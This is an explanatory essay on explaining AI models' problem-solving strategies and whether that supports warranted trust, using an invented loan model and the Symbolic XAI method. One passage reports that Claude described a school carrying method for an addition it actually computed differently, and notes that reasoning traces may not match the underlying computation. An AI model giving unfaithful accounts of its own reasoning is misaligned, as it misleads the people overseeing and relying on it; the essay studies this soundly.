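# Explaining an AI model's problem-solving strategy, and whether this helps people trust it correctly

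## What it means to explain a model's strategy

Explainable AI is a field of research that aims to make AI models' behaviour understandable to people. Most of its methods take a single output, such as a diagnosis or a credit decision, and identify which parts of the input contributed to it. Researchers call these parts features. A feature can be a word in a sentence, a region of an image or an applicant's income. A feature attribution is an explanation that scores each feature's contribution to one output. For images, researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap, a coloured layer over the picture.

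Such scores don't show how the model combined the features. Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) ask in *Towards Symbolic XAI* whether people may also need to see a model's problem-solving strategy. One of their examples is the sentence "That was not bad", which a model correctly rates as positive. A feature attribution gives high scores to "not" and "bad", although either word without the other barely changes the output.

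A model's strategy is the way it combines information to reach its outputs across many inputs. A strategy-level explanation describes relations, concepts, rules or steps, not only scores for single features.

### One refused loan at four levels

In an invented example, a bank trains a model on the records of past borrowers, including whether they repaid. For each new applicant, the model receives four yes-or-no entries: heavy debt, a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the borrower cannot), recent overdrafts, and late bills. It returns a risk score between 0 and 100, and the bank refuses everyone above 35. One applicant has heavy debt, no guarantor, recent overdrafts, and late bills, so she scores 50 and the bank refuses her.

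**Feature scores.** The bank compares her with a typical approved applicant, who has a guarantor, little debt, a clean payment record and a risk score of 10. A feature attribution divides the 40-point difference between their scores among her debt (10 points), missing guarantor (10), overdrafts (12) and late bills (8). She may conclude that paying off her debt would lower her score from 50 to 40, and that the bank would still refuse her.

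**A relation between features**

She would be wrong, and the bank can see this by running the model on altered versions of her application. Her overdrafts and late bills are the same in every row.

| Heavy debt | Guarantor | Risk score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 50 | refused |
| yes | yes | 30 | approved |
| no | no | 30 | approved |
| no | yes | 30 | approved |

Debt matters only when there is no guarantor. Paying off the debt or finding a guarantor would each lower her score by 20 points, but doing both would lower it no further. The attribution had split this joint effect equally between the debt and the lack of a guarantor. Some methods, such as Symbolic XAI, compute a score for the relation itself.

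The split also depends on which applicants the bank compares her with. If the bank had compared her with approved applicants who owe little but have no guarantor, the debt would have received all 20 points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports a shift of this kind. When the comparison was with approved applicants who had more similar histories of missed payments, revolving credit became the largest contribution to the unfavourable score.

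An explanation can describe a model's strategy in terms of **concepts**. A loan officer who saw overdrafts and late bills together would call them signs of financial strain. Suppose a bank's analysts look inside its loan model and find one internal quantity that rises with either sign and feeds into the risk score. They can then explain a refusal by saying that signs of financial strain added 20 points. Since the model contains only a number, which the analysts named themselves, they have to show that it tracks strain and not something that merely tends to accompany it. Concepts are also related to one another. For example, a schnauzer is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of animal. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) points out that most methods test a model's concepts one at a time and miss these relations.

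**A rule for all applicants.** The bank's model refuses anyone who has heavy debt, no guarantor and at least one sign of financial strain, and it approves everyone else. Four yes-or-no entries allow only sixteen possible applications, so the analysts can check the rule against all of them (it refuses three). Real credit models use many more features, often with continuous values, and a short rule may fit them only roughly. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) describes one such simplification for credit-card default. It starts with a formula that multiplies a few features together, each raised to a fitted power, then keeps the direction in which each feature pushes the result but drops the features' relative strengths. The paper also derives a way to predict, from the training data alone, how closely the simplified rule will match the formula.

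### Why someone has to infer the strategy

The model learned the rule about debt and guarantors during training; nobody at the bank wrote it. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the risk scores fit the repayment records better. The resulting strategy is implicit in those numbers, and a person who reads them will not find it stated anywhere. A conventional scorecard, by contrast, assigns points to each characteristic of an applicant, so a reader can see how the points add up to the total.

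Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, call a system interpretable if its users can study and understand the mathematics that turns its inputs into outputs. They doubt that most users could do this with a deep neural network, a model that passes its input through many layers of learned transformations. They call a system comprehensible if it emits words or pictures along with its output. In their view, such systems lack a stated line of reasoning, so the user has to connect these symbols using her own knowledge, and two users may explain the same decision differently.

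If a model is not interpretable by design, researchers have to reconstruct its strategy after training. They call the result a post-hoc explanation. They can change the input and see how the output changes, as the bank did with its four versions of one application, or they can examine the model's internal computation.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of the second approach. It examines how Anthropic's language model, Claude, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found two computations running in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other calculated the exact last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of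 doing them. Even on short prompts, the tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed several hours to understand the result.

Many language models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The model generates this trace the same way it generates any other text. The trace may not match the computation that produced the answer, even though it reads like a description of the model's strategy.

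### One decision and general behaviour

The scores and the table explain only the woman's refusal, not how the bank's model treats applicants in general. Suppose a man also has heavy debt and no guarantor, but has never overdrawn his account or paid a bill late. His risk score is 30 and he gets the loan. So although the debt and the missing guarantor led to the woman's refusal, the model does not refuse everyone who has heavy debt and no guarantor.

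Researchers call an explanation of one output local and a description of general behaviour global. The relation between debt and guarantor has the form of a strategy even when it comes from a single application, but it only describes a strategy once someone has checked that it holds for other applicants. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) observe in *Levels of explainable artificial intelligence for human-aligned conversational explanations* that the vast majority of work in the field offers "narrow" explanations, which explain how a system reached one decision from one piece of data.

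People easily mistake a local explanation, which covers a single case, for a general account of the model. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) cites several studies in which users did this. It also reports interviews with nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Each participant saw three kinds of local explanation. They mostly read the explanations correctly, but often relied on their own assumptions when a question went beyond what the explanations contained. For example, one display was a curve showing how an applicant's score would change as a single feature changed. Participants treated the look of the curve as evidence of how important the feature was, an inference the method does not support.

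### Two senses of "human-aligned"

Writers on this subject often want explanations, or the models behind them, to be "human-aligned", a term that covers two largely unrelated properties.

A readable explanation uses its reader's own terms, but the strategy it reports may not be one that the person judging the model regards as a proper way to solve the problem. Schnake and colleagues want logical formulas that people can read, and they also want to find out whether a model's strategies fit human expectations of how to tackle a problem. *B-cos LM* (2025), a paper on making language models easier to explain, defines these two properties separately and notes that an explanation can be easy to understand without matching the way people reason. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between two imaginary systems that both accurately communicate how they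 reached a decision. One reasons much as a thoughtful, informed person would, while the other reasons in a way that can feel foreign.

People may be able to read a model's rule even if it isn't one they would expect, and the reverse is also possible. A printout of several thousand internal numbers might encode exactly the rule that the bank's loan officers apply, but none of them could recognize it. Now suppose that the bank trains another model but forgets to remove the file numbers from the old records. Years ago, staff moved the files of borrowers who had fallen behind to a separate office, where every file number begins with a 7. The new model learns to refuse applications whose file number begins with a 7. Anyone can read that rule, but no loan officer would have expected it.

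The file-number model does very well on the old records. But new applications all have numbers that begin with a 1, so it approves everybody. Its strategy is a shortcut, meaning that it works on the available examples through a pattern unrelated to the intended task and fails when that pattern is missing.

A readable explanation is most useful in this situation. If it shows the strategy the loan officers expected, it confirms their expectation. If it shows that the model relies on the file number, they have found a fault that the accuracy on old records had hidden, and they can remove the file numbers before the model handles any new applications. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) states that "it is those implausible explanations that are really useful". Boggust and colleagues found a milder case in an image classifier. They expected it to group things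 by biology or by use, but it relied on visual traits such as colour.

An unexpected strategy is not necessarily bad, and what counts as expected depends on who is judging. One loan officer may think it obvious that a guarantor makes the applicant's debts irrelevant, while a colleague thinks ignoring them is reckless. Someone who knows nothing about lending may have no expectation at all. The expectation itself is sometimes wrong. In another of their case studies, Boggust and colleagues had four medical experts compare the labels in a hospital dataset with the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and some of the mismatches revealed known problems in the classification.

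### Faithful, plausible, reliance, warranted trust

The loan officers can act on the file-number rule only if the model follows it. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two, and one of their examples also applies to the bank. Suppose the bank adds a text generator trained on letters that loan officers once wrote to refused applicants. When the file-number model refuses someone, the generator writes that the applicant's debts are too high. This letter is plausible but unfaithful, because the model refused the applicant for having a file number that begins with a 7. Hardly anyone would believe a faithful letter giving that reason.

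Plausibility is closely tied to the expected strategy. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), people judge the steps in an explanation by how well they match the steps they already believe are correct, even if they do not know the right answer. Faithfulness is harder to establish because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and may measure different things. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful it is, and for which inputs.

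Reliance is acting on a model's output. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. A person can rely on a model without trusting it. For example, a loan officer may distrust the model but follow it because the bank requires her to. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses the usual terms over-reliance for accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice. An officer who agrees with every output of a very accurate model will usually be right, but she does not rely on it appropriately, because she would have accepted its errors too.

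Trust in a model is warranted when it is caused by the model being trustworthy for the stated purpose. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives this definition and proposes testing for warranted trust by making the model worse or better and seeing whether people's trust changes. If the loan officers trust the model because its screens look professional, their trust won't change when its predictions get worse, so it is unwarranted even if the predictions are now excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction: trust can be appropriate, in that it matches what the model can do, without being warranted.

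## The argument that seeing the strategy can justify trust

If trust is warranted only when a model's trustworthiness causes it, people need some way of detecting that trustworthiness. Schnake and colleagues think that the model's strategy can help. They call it a key step towards trustworthy AI to understand how models reach decisions, and particularly whether their strategies fit human expectations of how to tackle problems "at an abstract level". They offer this as a motivation for their method and do not argue for it step by step. The argument behind it seems to need five premises:

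1. Models with equal test scores can use different strategies.
2. A model's strategy determines what it does with inputs that the test did not cover.
3. People's expectations about how to solve a problem carry information about which strategies will keep working.
4. A strategy-level explanation describes the strategy in the terms in which people hold those expectations.
5. People can compare the explanation with their expectations and adjust their reliance on the model.

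If all five hold, someone who sees the strategy learns something she could not learn from the test score, and she can act on it.

### Equal scores and untested inputs (premises 1 and 2)

The bank now has two models, one that follows the rule about debt, guarantors and financial strain and one that follows the file-number rule. Suppose each classifies 95 of every 100 old records correctly. The score gives the bank no reason to prefer either, although only the first will be useful next year. Audits have found similar shortcuts in real models.

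Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, but is still useful to someone who knows when it is right. Suppose (the numbers here are invented) that a credit model is right about 45 of 50 salaried applicants and only 5 of 50 self-employed ones. Once an explanation reveals this pattern, a loan officer can use the model for salaried applicants, although its overall accuracy is still 50%. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means knowing the patterns that separate its correct outputs from its wrong ones, rather than trusting its general performance.

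Premise 2 is close to true by definition, because a strategy is the way a model gets from inputs to outputs. Anyone who knows the file-number rule can predict that the model will approve every new applicant. However, people see a description of the strategy, and descriptions simplify. If the description omits part of the computation, its readers may fail to predict how the model will treat a new input. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so their strategy determines only how probable each answer is.

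The premise matters only for inputs that have not been tested. The bank's analysts could run their first model on all sixteen possible applications, and after that they could learn nothing more about its outputs from the rule. Language models have far too many possible inputs to test them all. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) is a critique of using these models in place of human participants in psychology experiments. It argues that there is no theoretical basis for believing that a capability measured on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) extends to different inputs. When the researchers reworded moral scenarios, the models' answers no longer consistently matched people's.

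People can know what a model will do without knowing whether it will be right. In a recession, many guarantors may be unable to pay. The bank's first model would keep following its rule and approving applicants who have a guarantor, and more of those loans would fail. People need to know something about lending to judge whether the model's strategy will keep working.

### Whether expectations are a good guide (premise 3)

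Loan officers expect a guarantor to matter because a guarantor pays when the borrower cannot, and that reason applies to new applicants as much as to old ones. They also know how the office assigns file numbers, so they can see that the file-number pattern will end when the filing system changes. The old records contain neither piece of knowledge, so in this case the officers' expectations add information that the test score doesn't provide.

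But people also base their expectations of models on their experience of other people, which can mislead them. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalize from a language model's answers. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks, on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.

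For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs likely to change people's estimates, and asked about those more often. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, BERT ranked them in the right order about 81% of the time. A baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was correct did so 60% of the time. People evidently generalize in regular ways. BERT predicted, for example, that a wrong answer is more likely to change someone's estimate than a right one.

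The researchers then compared BERT's estimates of people's confidence with the actual answers of eight language models. A model scored higher the more confident people were about the questions it answered correctly and the less confident they were about those it got wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the much smaller Alpaca came last, at 0.466. The researchers also increased the weight on wrong answers to represent a user who relies on a model only if she is at least 99% sure it will be right. With this weighting, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, and Alpaca came first, at 0.392.

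A more capable model can do worse in this way because people choose which questions to give it. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

where *t* is 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not, and *h* is the share of its work that consists of that question. A better model has more questions with *t* = 1, but it may also change *h*. In their example, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. People soon learn to use the arithmetic model for arithmetic only, and it never fails them. They conclude that the other model is good at mathematics, and give it all three kinds of question. If they ask each kind equally often, a third of its answers are wrong, even though it can answer everything that the arithmetic model can.

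Real models had gaps of this sort. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly answered a question about which players had swapped positions in a soccer match, but got a nearly identical problem wrong. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly.

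The reversal at the cautious end depends on small differences, and on BERT's estimates rather than the beliefs of people who had used these eight models. All eight date from 2023 or earlier, much stronger models have since replaced them, and there seems to be no direct replication on newer models. In related work, according to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) showed that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models, to which those ideas do not apply.

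The participants in Vafa and colleagues' study saw answers but not strategies, so the results do not test premise 3 directly. If anything, they are a reason to want more than a handful of sample answers. Vafa and colleagues suggest studying how explanations would affect people's generalizations. The results also suggest that only some expectations should count. Knowing what guarantors do is a good basis for judging a lending model, but the expectation that anyone who understands economics can usually add is a poor basis for judging a language model, because it is a fact about people.

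### Whether people can make the comparison (premises 4 and 5)

A loan officer who expects a guarantor to cancel the effect of debt needs to see how the model relates the two, because separate scores for each can't show this. Schnake and colleagues make the same argument about language. People understand a sentence through its grammar as well as its individual words, so an explanation method meant to build trust should be able to recover grammatical rules. In "That was not bad", for example, a reader expects "not" to reverse the meaning of "bad".

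Many expectations are simpler than this. One example from Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues is that a model should not base any decision on the number of commas in a text. A user may need only a score for the commas to find a violation, just as the loan officers need only a score for the file number. Premise 4 therefore supports strategy-level explanations mainly for expectations about how pieces of information combine. For other expectations, a good feature attribution may be enough.

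The right amount of detail also depends on what the user wants to check. A very coarse explanation can include it, and an accurate, easy-to-follow one can leave it out. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues give the example of a doctor who cites respectable studies for her claims. Her patient does not have to understand the studies; it is enough that they are respectable and agree with what she says.

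Premise 5 is a claim about human behaviour. Researchers test it by giving people explanations and checking whether they reject more of a model's wrong outputs. Some people cannot compare the model's strategy with what they expect, because they don't know enough about the subject to expect anything. A small decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a short series of questions, is easy to read, but someone who knows nothing about the disease it diagnoses won't know which questions to expect. In the bank example, the argument works better for the loan officers than for most of the applicants.

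### Trust from reasoning and trust from behaviour

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues' theory of trust helps show what the five premises achieve. In their account, a person trusts a model if she believes it will keep to a certain contract and accepts that she may be harmed if it does not. A contract here is any behaviour she counts on, written down or not. A loan officer may count on the bank's model to predict who will repay, while an applicant counts on it not to discriminate by race. A model can keep one of these contracts and break the other, so Jacovi and colleagues insist that any discussion of trust in a model should specify the contract.

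Contracts also depend on context. A medical model may do well on patients who resemble those in its training data and badly on patients with unusual features. Trust also requires that something be at risk. The loan officer could lend to someone who defaults, and the applicant could lose a loan he deserves. Asking people whether they trust a model on a task where a wrong answer has no consequences for them does not measure trust in this sense.

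They divide the causes of warranted trust into two types. **Intrinsic trust** comes from the model's reasoning. A person gains it only if she understands the model's true reasoning process and that process matches her prior beliefs about good reasoning for the task. **Extrinsic trust** comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. It requires a trustworthy model and a trustworthy evaluation, meaning one that tests the model on cases like those in which people will later rely on it.

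The requirement that she understand the reasoning corresponds to premise 4 and to the part of premise 5 about people being able to make the comparison. But the theory is about the *true* reasoning process, and none of the five premises guarantees that the explanation is faithful, so the argument must also assume this. If the explanation is wrong, the loan officers are comparing their expectations with a strategy the model does not use.

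Premise 3 supports the requirement that the model's reasoning match her beliefs, because it gives a reason to count a match as evidence. But a match helps justify trust only if the beliefs are informed. Suppose the loan officers all believed in astrology, and the model refused every applicant born under Scorpio. They would understand its reasoning and approve of it, but their approval would not be evidence that it could predict repayment.

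Extrinsic trust can fail because two models can pass the same evaluation with different strategies and then behave differently on cases the evaluation left out (premises 1 and 2).

The theory also allows for **warranted distrust**, which is distrust caused by a model's inability to keep its contract. When the loan officers see the file-number rule, they should trust the model less. An explanation that has this effect has succeeded, although it would count as a failure in a survey that measured only whether explanations increase trust.

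### Whether a good test record is enough

Some critics of explainability requirements think extrinsic trust is enough, and they point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for decades, and scientists are still unsure why it stabilizes mood. Patients rely on both drugs because trials and long use have shown that they help.

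Convincing explanations, however, have led doctors astray. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, reasoning that the cancer was less likely to return if they took out more tissue. Clinical trials eventually showed that patients who had less drastic operations survived just as long. The critics conclude that a hospital should ask whether a model has proved accurate for its intended use. Patients could die if the hospital chose a less accurate model to get an explanation.

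Part of this objection does not apply to the argument about strategies. Schnake and colleagues explain a model after training without changing its predictions, so a hospital that uses their method loses no accuracy. The loss occurs when someone replaces a complex model with a simpler one that people can read directly.

The more important reply is that a test record covers only the conditions tested. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues note that when people use data to validate a model, they assume that the data are accurate and representative, that the world will not change much, and that the measure of success reflects the contract. The file-number model had an excellent record and failed because the filing system changed. Good testing does catch many shortcuts, and a defender of testing could fairly answer that the bank should have tried the model on new applications, where it would have noticed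 within a day that the model refused nobody.

Other failures take much longer to appear. Suppose a model favours applicants from one branch because the manager there has always talked risky borrowers out of applying. She retires, and her successor lets everyone apply. The model keeps favouring the branch, and the bank finds out years later, when the loans go bad. Someone who had seen the rule could have asked why the branch mattered, and then watched for a change of manager. Knowing the strategy helps people identify which changes would make the old test results obsolete.

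Even so, much of the objection still holds. The surgeons had a clear expectation about how to treat breast cancer, and it was wrong, so their case counts against premise 3. Expectations are only as reliable as the understanding behind them. Lenders know why guarantors help, but psychiatrists do not fully know why lithium does. In fields with poor theories, a strategy that surprises the experts may be better than the one they would have chosen. A strategy that looks sensible can also be inaccurate, so an explanation can never replace a test. A hospital would be wrong to reject a model merely because nobody can explain it if the hospital can test the model under the conditions of actual use, sees the outcomes quickly and has reason to think that little will change.

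A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, also does not conclude that every medical AI system must be explainable, though it finds the case against black-box algorithms compelling when they act autonomously.

### Whether people meet the same standard

Another objection is that nobody demands this much of human decision-makers. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics of opaque AI overestimate how transparent people are. When people give reasons for a decision, they do not report the mental process that led to it, and they are often mistaken about their own motives. The paper quotes a researcher who says that human credit checkers decide largely on their first few seconds with an applicant and on how much they like him, so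 a well-groomed young person has a better chance than someone unshaven and dishevelled. It also cites a review of psychological research which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly.

Zerilli and colleagues see a double standard in proposals like one from a UK House of Lords committee. The committee wrote in 2018 that no AI system should have a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, and accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues fear that the requirement would keep such systems out of the fields that could gain most from them.

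Zerilli and colleagues favour a legal right to explanations, but they dispute which kind people should ask for. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by a system's physics, by its design, and by its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays home on Saturday night because she is saving for a house, her friends want to hear that reason, not an account of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should resemble reasons of this kind. They should be short and selective, and leave out the system's "innards".

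This supports premise 4, since it is an argument for explaining models in the terms people already use to justify decisions. But Zerilli and colleagues think it is most useful to tell someone how much weight each factor had in a decision. Those weights can mislead, as they did when the refused applicant considered paying off her debt. An explanation can describe how the factors combine without describing the model's internal workings. Their list also includes explanations of what would have to change for the outcome to be different, and one of those would have given her the right answer.

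Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* is the most direct reply. Hill grants that AI systems may be as transparent as people, but says the important difference is in the processes nobody can see. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly stable and similar across people. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and serve different goals. An AI system might, for instance, develop new forms of discrimination and new ways of hiding them, whereas human prejudice takes predictable forms. Hill adds that if new kinds of humans appeared who varied as much as AI systems do, we should not entrust our decisions to them either. He sees no double standard, because he judges both humans and AI systems by how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are.

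People can fill in the gaps in one another's explanations. When a loan officer at the bank says that an applicant's debts were too high, her manager has a good idea of how she thinks about debt and knows her likely faults. If he worries that she favours well-dressed applicants, he can have her decide from the paperwork alone. When a model produces the same sentence, he has no such background knowledge, and the model may be basing its decision on file numbers. The results of Vafa and colleagues fit this reply, since their participants' confidence often rose on questions that the model then got wrong.

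Hill offers no measurements, however, and the difference he describes may depend on the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models behave as if they held a belief, which explanations of Dennett's third kind assume. The researchers inferred a single underlying belief from a model's answers to questions about probabilities, then used it to predict the model's decisions. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. An explanation in terms of beliefs may therefore be reasonable for one model and misleading for another, so it needs to be checked for each model.

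Zerilli and colleagues are still right that people's stated reasons are a poor benchmark. If loan officers say they look at debts but actually respond to haircuts, a model that follows their stated reasons may be better than they are, and one that copies their behavior would be worse. Zerilli and colleagues are also right that scrutiny should depend on what is at stake. A person who can deploy an army should have to explain more than a program that recommends films. They accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

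## Scoring logical relations between features: the Symbolic XAI method

Symbolic XAI, which Schnake and colleagues published in 2024, can score a combination of features, such as the refused applicant's debt and missing guarantor. They tried it on language, pictures of faces and a molecule.

Schnake and colleagues criticize older methods in the abstract of the 2025 journal version. Heatmaps, they write, typically give only one level of detail. Logical rules can express more, but they often misdescribe the model or require one designed to be self-explanatory, which limits what it can learn.

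Symbolic XAI works directly on a finished model, dividing one of its outputs among groups of features. Another approach is to build a second, simpler system that imitates the model with "if ... then" rules. BIFOLD's *Towards understanding the logical reasoning of AI models*, an account for general readers by the Berlin institute behind the research, argues that such rules only mimic the model's decisions and don't reveal how it works.

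### Splitting an output into terms

Let X be an input, such as a sentence, and f(X) the model's output for it. In a model that rates sentiment, a number above zero could mean "positive" and a number below zero "negative". The method writes the output as a sum with one term, μ, for every subset L of the features:

$$f(X) = \sum_{L} \mu_L$$

A two-word phrase has four subsets: no words, each word alone, and both together. Many sets of numbers would add up to the right total, so the method needs a rule for choosing them. One option is the Harsanyi dividend, which takes its name from John Harsanyi, an economist who studied how people who cooperate might share what they gain. Let X_S be the input with only the features in S left in it, and |L| the number of features in L. Then

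$$\mu_L = \sum_{S \subseteq L} (-1)^{|L|-|S|} f(X_S)$$

Because of the plus and minus signs, each term measures what a group of features adds beyond the contributions of all the smaller groups within it.

Take the phrase "not bad" and suppose that a sentiment model gives these outputs (the numbers are invented):

- nothing: 0
- "not": −0.2
- "bad": −1.5
- "not bad": 1.0

The term for the empty input is 0. The term for each single word is the model's output for that word alone minus its output for the empty input, which gives −0.2 for "not" and −1.5 for "bad". The joint term is the output for the phrase, minus the outputs for the two words, plus the output for the empty input, which gives 1.0 + 0.2 + 1.5 + 0 = 2.7. The four terms add up to 1.0, the model's output for the phrase.

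The same arithmetic applies to the refused loan. Its risk score was 30 with neither heavy debt nor a missing guarantor, 30 with only one of these problems, and 50 with both. The joint term is 50 − 30 − 30 + 30 = 20, so the whole increase comes from the two problems occurring together.

The term for three words starts with the model's output for all three, subtracts the outputs for each of the three pairs, adds back the outputs for each single word, and subtracts the output for no words. This takes eight runs of the model, and the term for four words takes sixteen.

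### What the scores for single words conceal

A Shapley score, which comes from the same branch of game theory, is a common kind of feature attribution. A word's score is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words to an empty input. If "not" is added first, it changes the output by −0.2, and "bad" then adds 1.2. If "bad" is added first, it changes the output by −1.5, and "not" then adds 2.5. The averages are 1.15 for "not" and −0.15 for "bad".

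These scores also follow from the dividends. Each word keeps its own term and receives half of the joint term, so "bad" gets −1.5 + 1.35 = −0.15. A strong negative effect and a strong positive one have nearly cancelled out, and the heatmap would show "bad" as a word of almost no importance. (In Schnake and colleagues' version of the example neither word does much by itself, so the scores mislead in the opposite direction and make both look important.)

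A different model could get exactly the same scores without combining the words at all:

| Input | Model that combines the words | Model that only adds them up |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 | 1.15 |
| "bad" | −1.5 | −0.15 |
| "not bad" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley score of "not" | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Shapley score of "bad" | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Joint term | 2.7 | 0 |

The additive model has learned to treat "not" as a positive word. It would rate "bad" on its own as almost neutral, which English speakers would not expect. Both models give the same output and the same heatmap for "not bad", so someone who saw only the heatmap could not tell which model they were using, but the joint term would distinguish them.

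### Asking about a relation

Few people want to read a list of every term, so Symbolic XAI lets a user pose a query, a logical formula that selects some of the subsets. A query that names a word selects the subsets containing it. AND requires two things together, and NOT requires that something be absent. The relevance of a query q is the weighted sum of the terms it selects:

$$R(q) = \sum_{L \text{ satisfies } q} w_L\, \mu_L$$

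With every weight w equal to 1, the queries for "not bad" come out as follows.

| Query | Terms it selects | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| not | −0.2 and 2.7 | 2.5 |
| bad | −1.5 and 2.7 | 1.2 |
| not AND bad | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| bad AND NOT not | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| not AND NOT bad | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The word "bad" has three different scores, all correct. Its relevance as a query is 1.2, because deleting it from the phrase would lower the output from 1.0 to −0.2. In the absence of "not", it contributes −1.5. Its Shapley score is −0.15, which the same formula produces if each term's weight is 1 divided by the number of words in the subset. A user has to know which score she is looking at. She also can't add up the scores of overlapping queries. The scores of 2.5 for "not" and 1.2 for "bad" add up to 3.7 rather than the output of 1.0, because the joint term is counted twice.

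BIFOLD gives a similar reading of a sentence containing "not very good", where the score measures support for a negative rating. The query "not AND good" contributes positively because the two words produce the negative meaning only together. The query for "good" without "not" contributes negatively.

A query containing NOT therefore concerns a text that the author did not write. This can be an advantage, as with the refused applicant, who wanted to know about a version of her application with less debt.

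### Tracing the terms through the network

Schnake and colleagues can also compute the terms without deleting anything. They build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output backwards layer by layer, dividing it among the connections until it reaches the input. Ordinary LRP then gives one score for each feature.

Symbolic XAI tracks routes through the model's layers. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) call such a route a walk in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*. Each walk passes through one unit in each layer and carries a share of the output. In a language model, the units can stand for word positions. With the two words "not" and "bad" and three layers, there are eight walks. One stays on "not", one stays on "bad", and six move between the two. The shares of those six add up to the joint term for "not bad".

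BIFOLD's claim that the resulting formulas "directly reflect" the model's internal workings is too strong for the terms that come from deleting words. The calculation uses only outputs, so two networks that respond identically to every shortened version of a sentence get identical terms, even if they compute their answers differently. The claim fits the propagation version better, because LRP uses the network's connections. But LRP replaces each layer's non-linear computation with a linear approximation, as Xiong and colleagues explain, and the shares depend on how good that approximation is. Researchers need to intervene on a network's internal quantities to find out whether it carries out a stated algorithm. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of symbolic explanation methods for deep learning, lists measuring causal faithfulness at scale as an open problem.

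Xiong and colleagues think that analysing only the input is not enough, so they extend walks to let an analyst score any set of units inside a network. They fix the total relevance of all walks at one and add up the relevance of the walks that pass through the chosen units, as one would probabilities. They divide the relevance of the walks through both unit A and unit B by the relevance of all walks through B to find how much of the flow through B also passes through A. They applied this method to VGG16, an image classifier, and found groups of units in several layers that together focused on characteristic features of the target class.

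Unlike probabilities, relevances can be negative, so these fractions can exceed 100%. For example, if the walks through both units have a total relevance of 0.3 and the other walks through B have −0.1, then all walks through B total 0.2 and the fraction is 150%. Formulas about units are also harder to read than formulas about words. People already know the words "not" and "bad", but someone has to work out what a unit in the middle of VGG16 responds to before readers can understand a formula about it.

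### Searching for the query that fits best

A user may not know what to ask, so Schnake and colleagues search automatically for the query that best summarizes an output. They calculate how well the subsets each candidate query selects correlate with the subsets' terms, and choose the query with the highest correlation. A good query selects the subsets with large positive terms and leaves out the rest.

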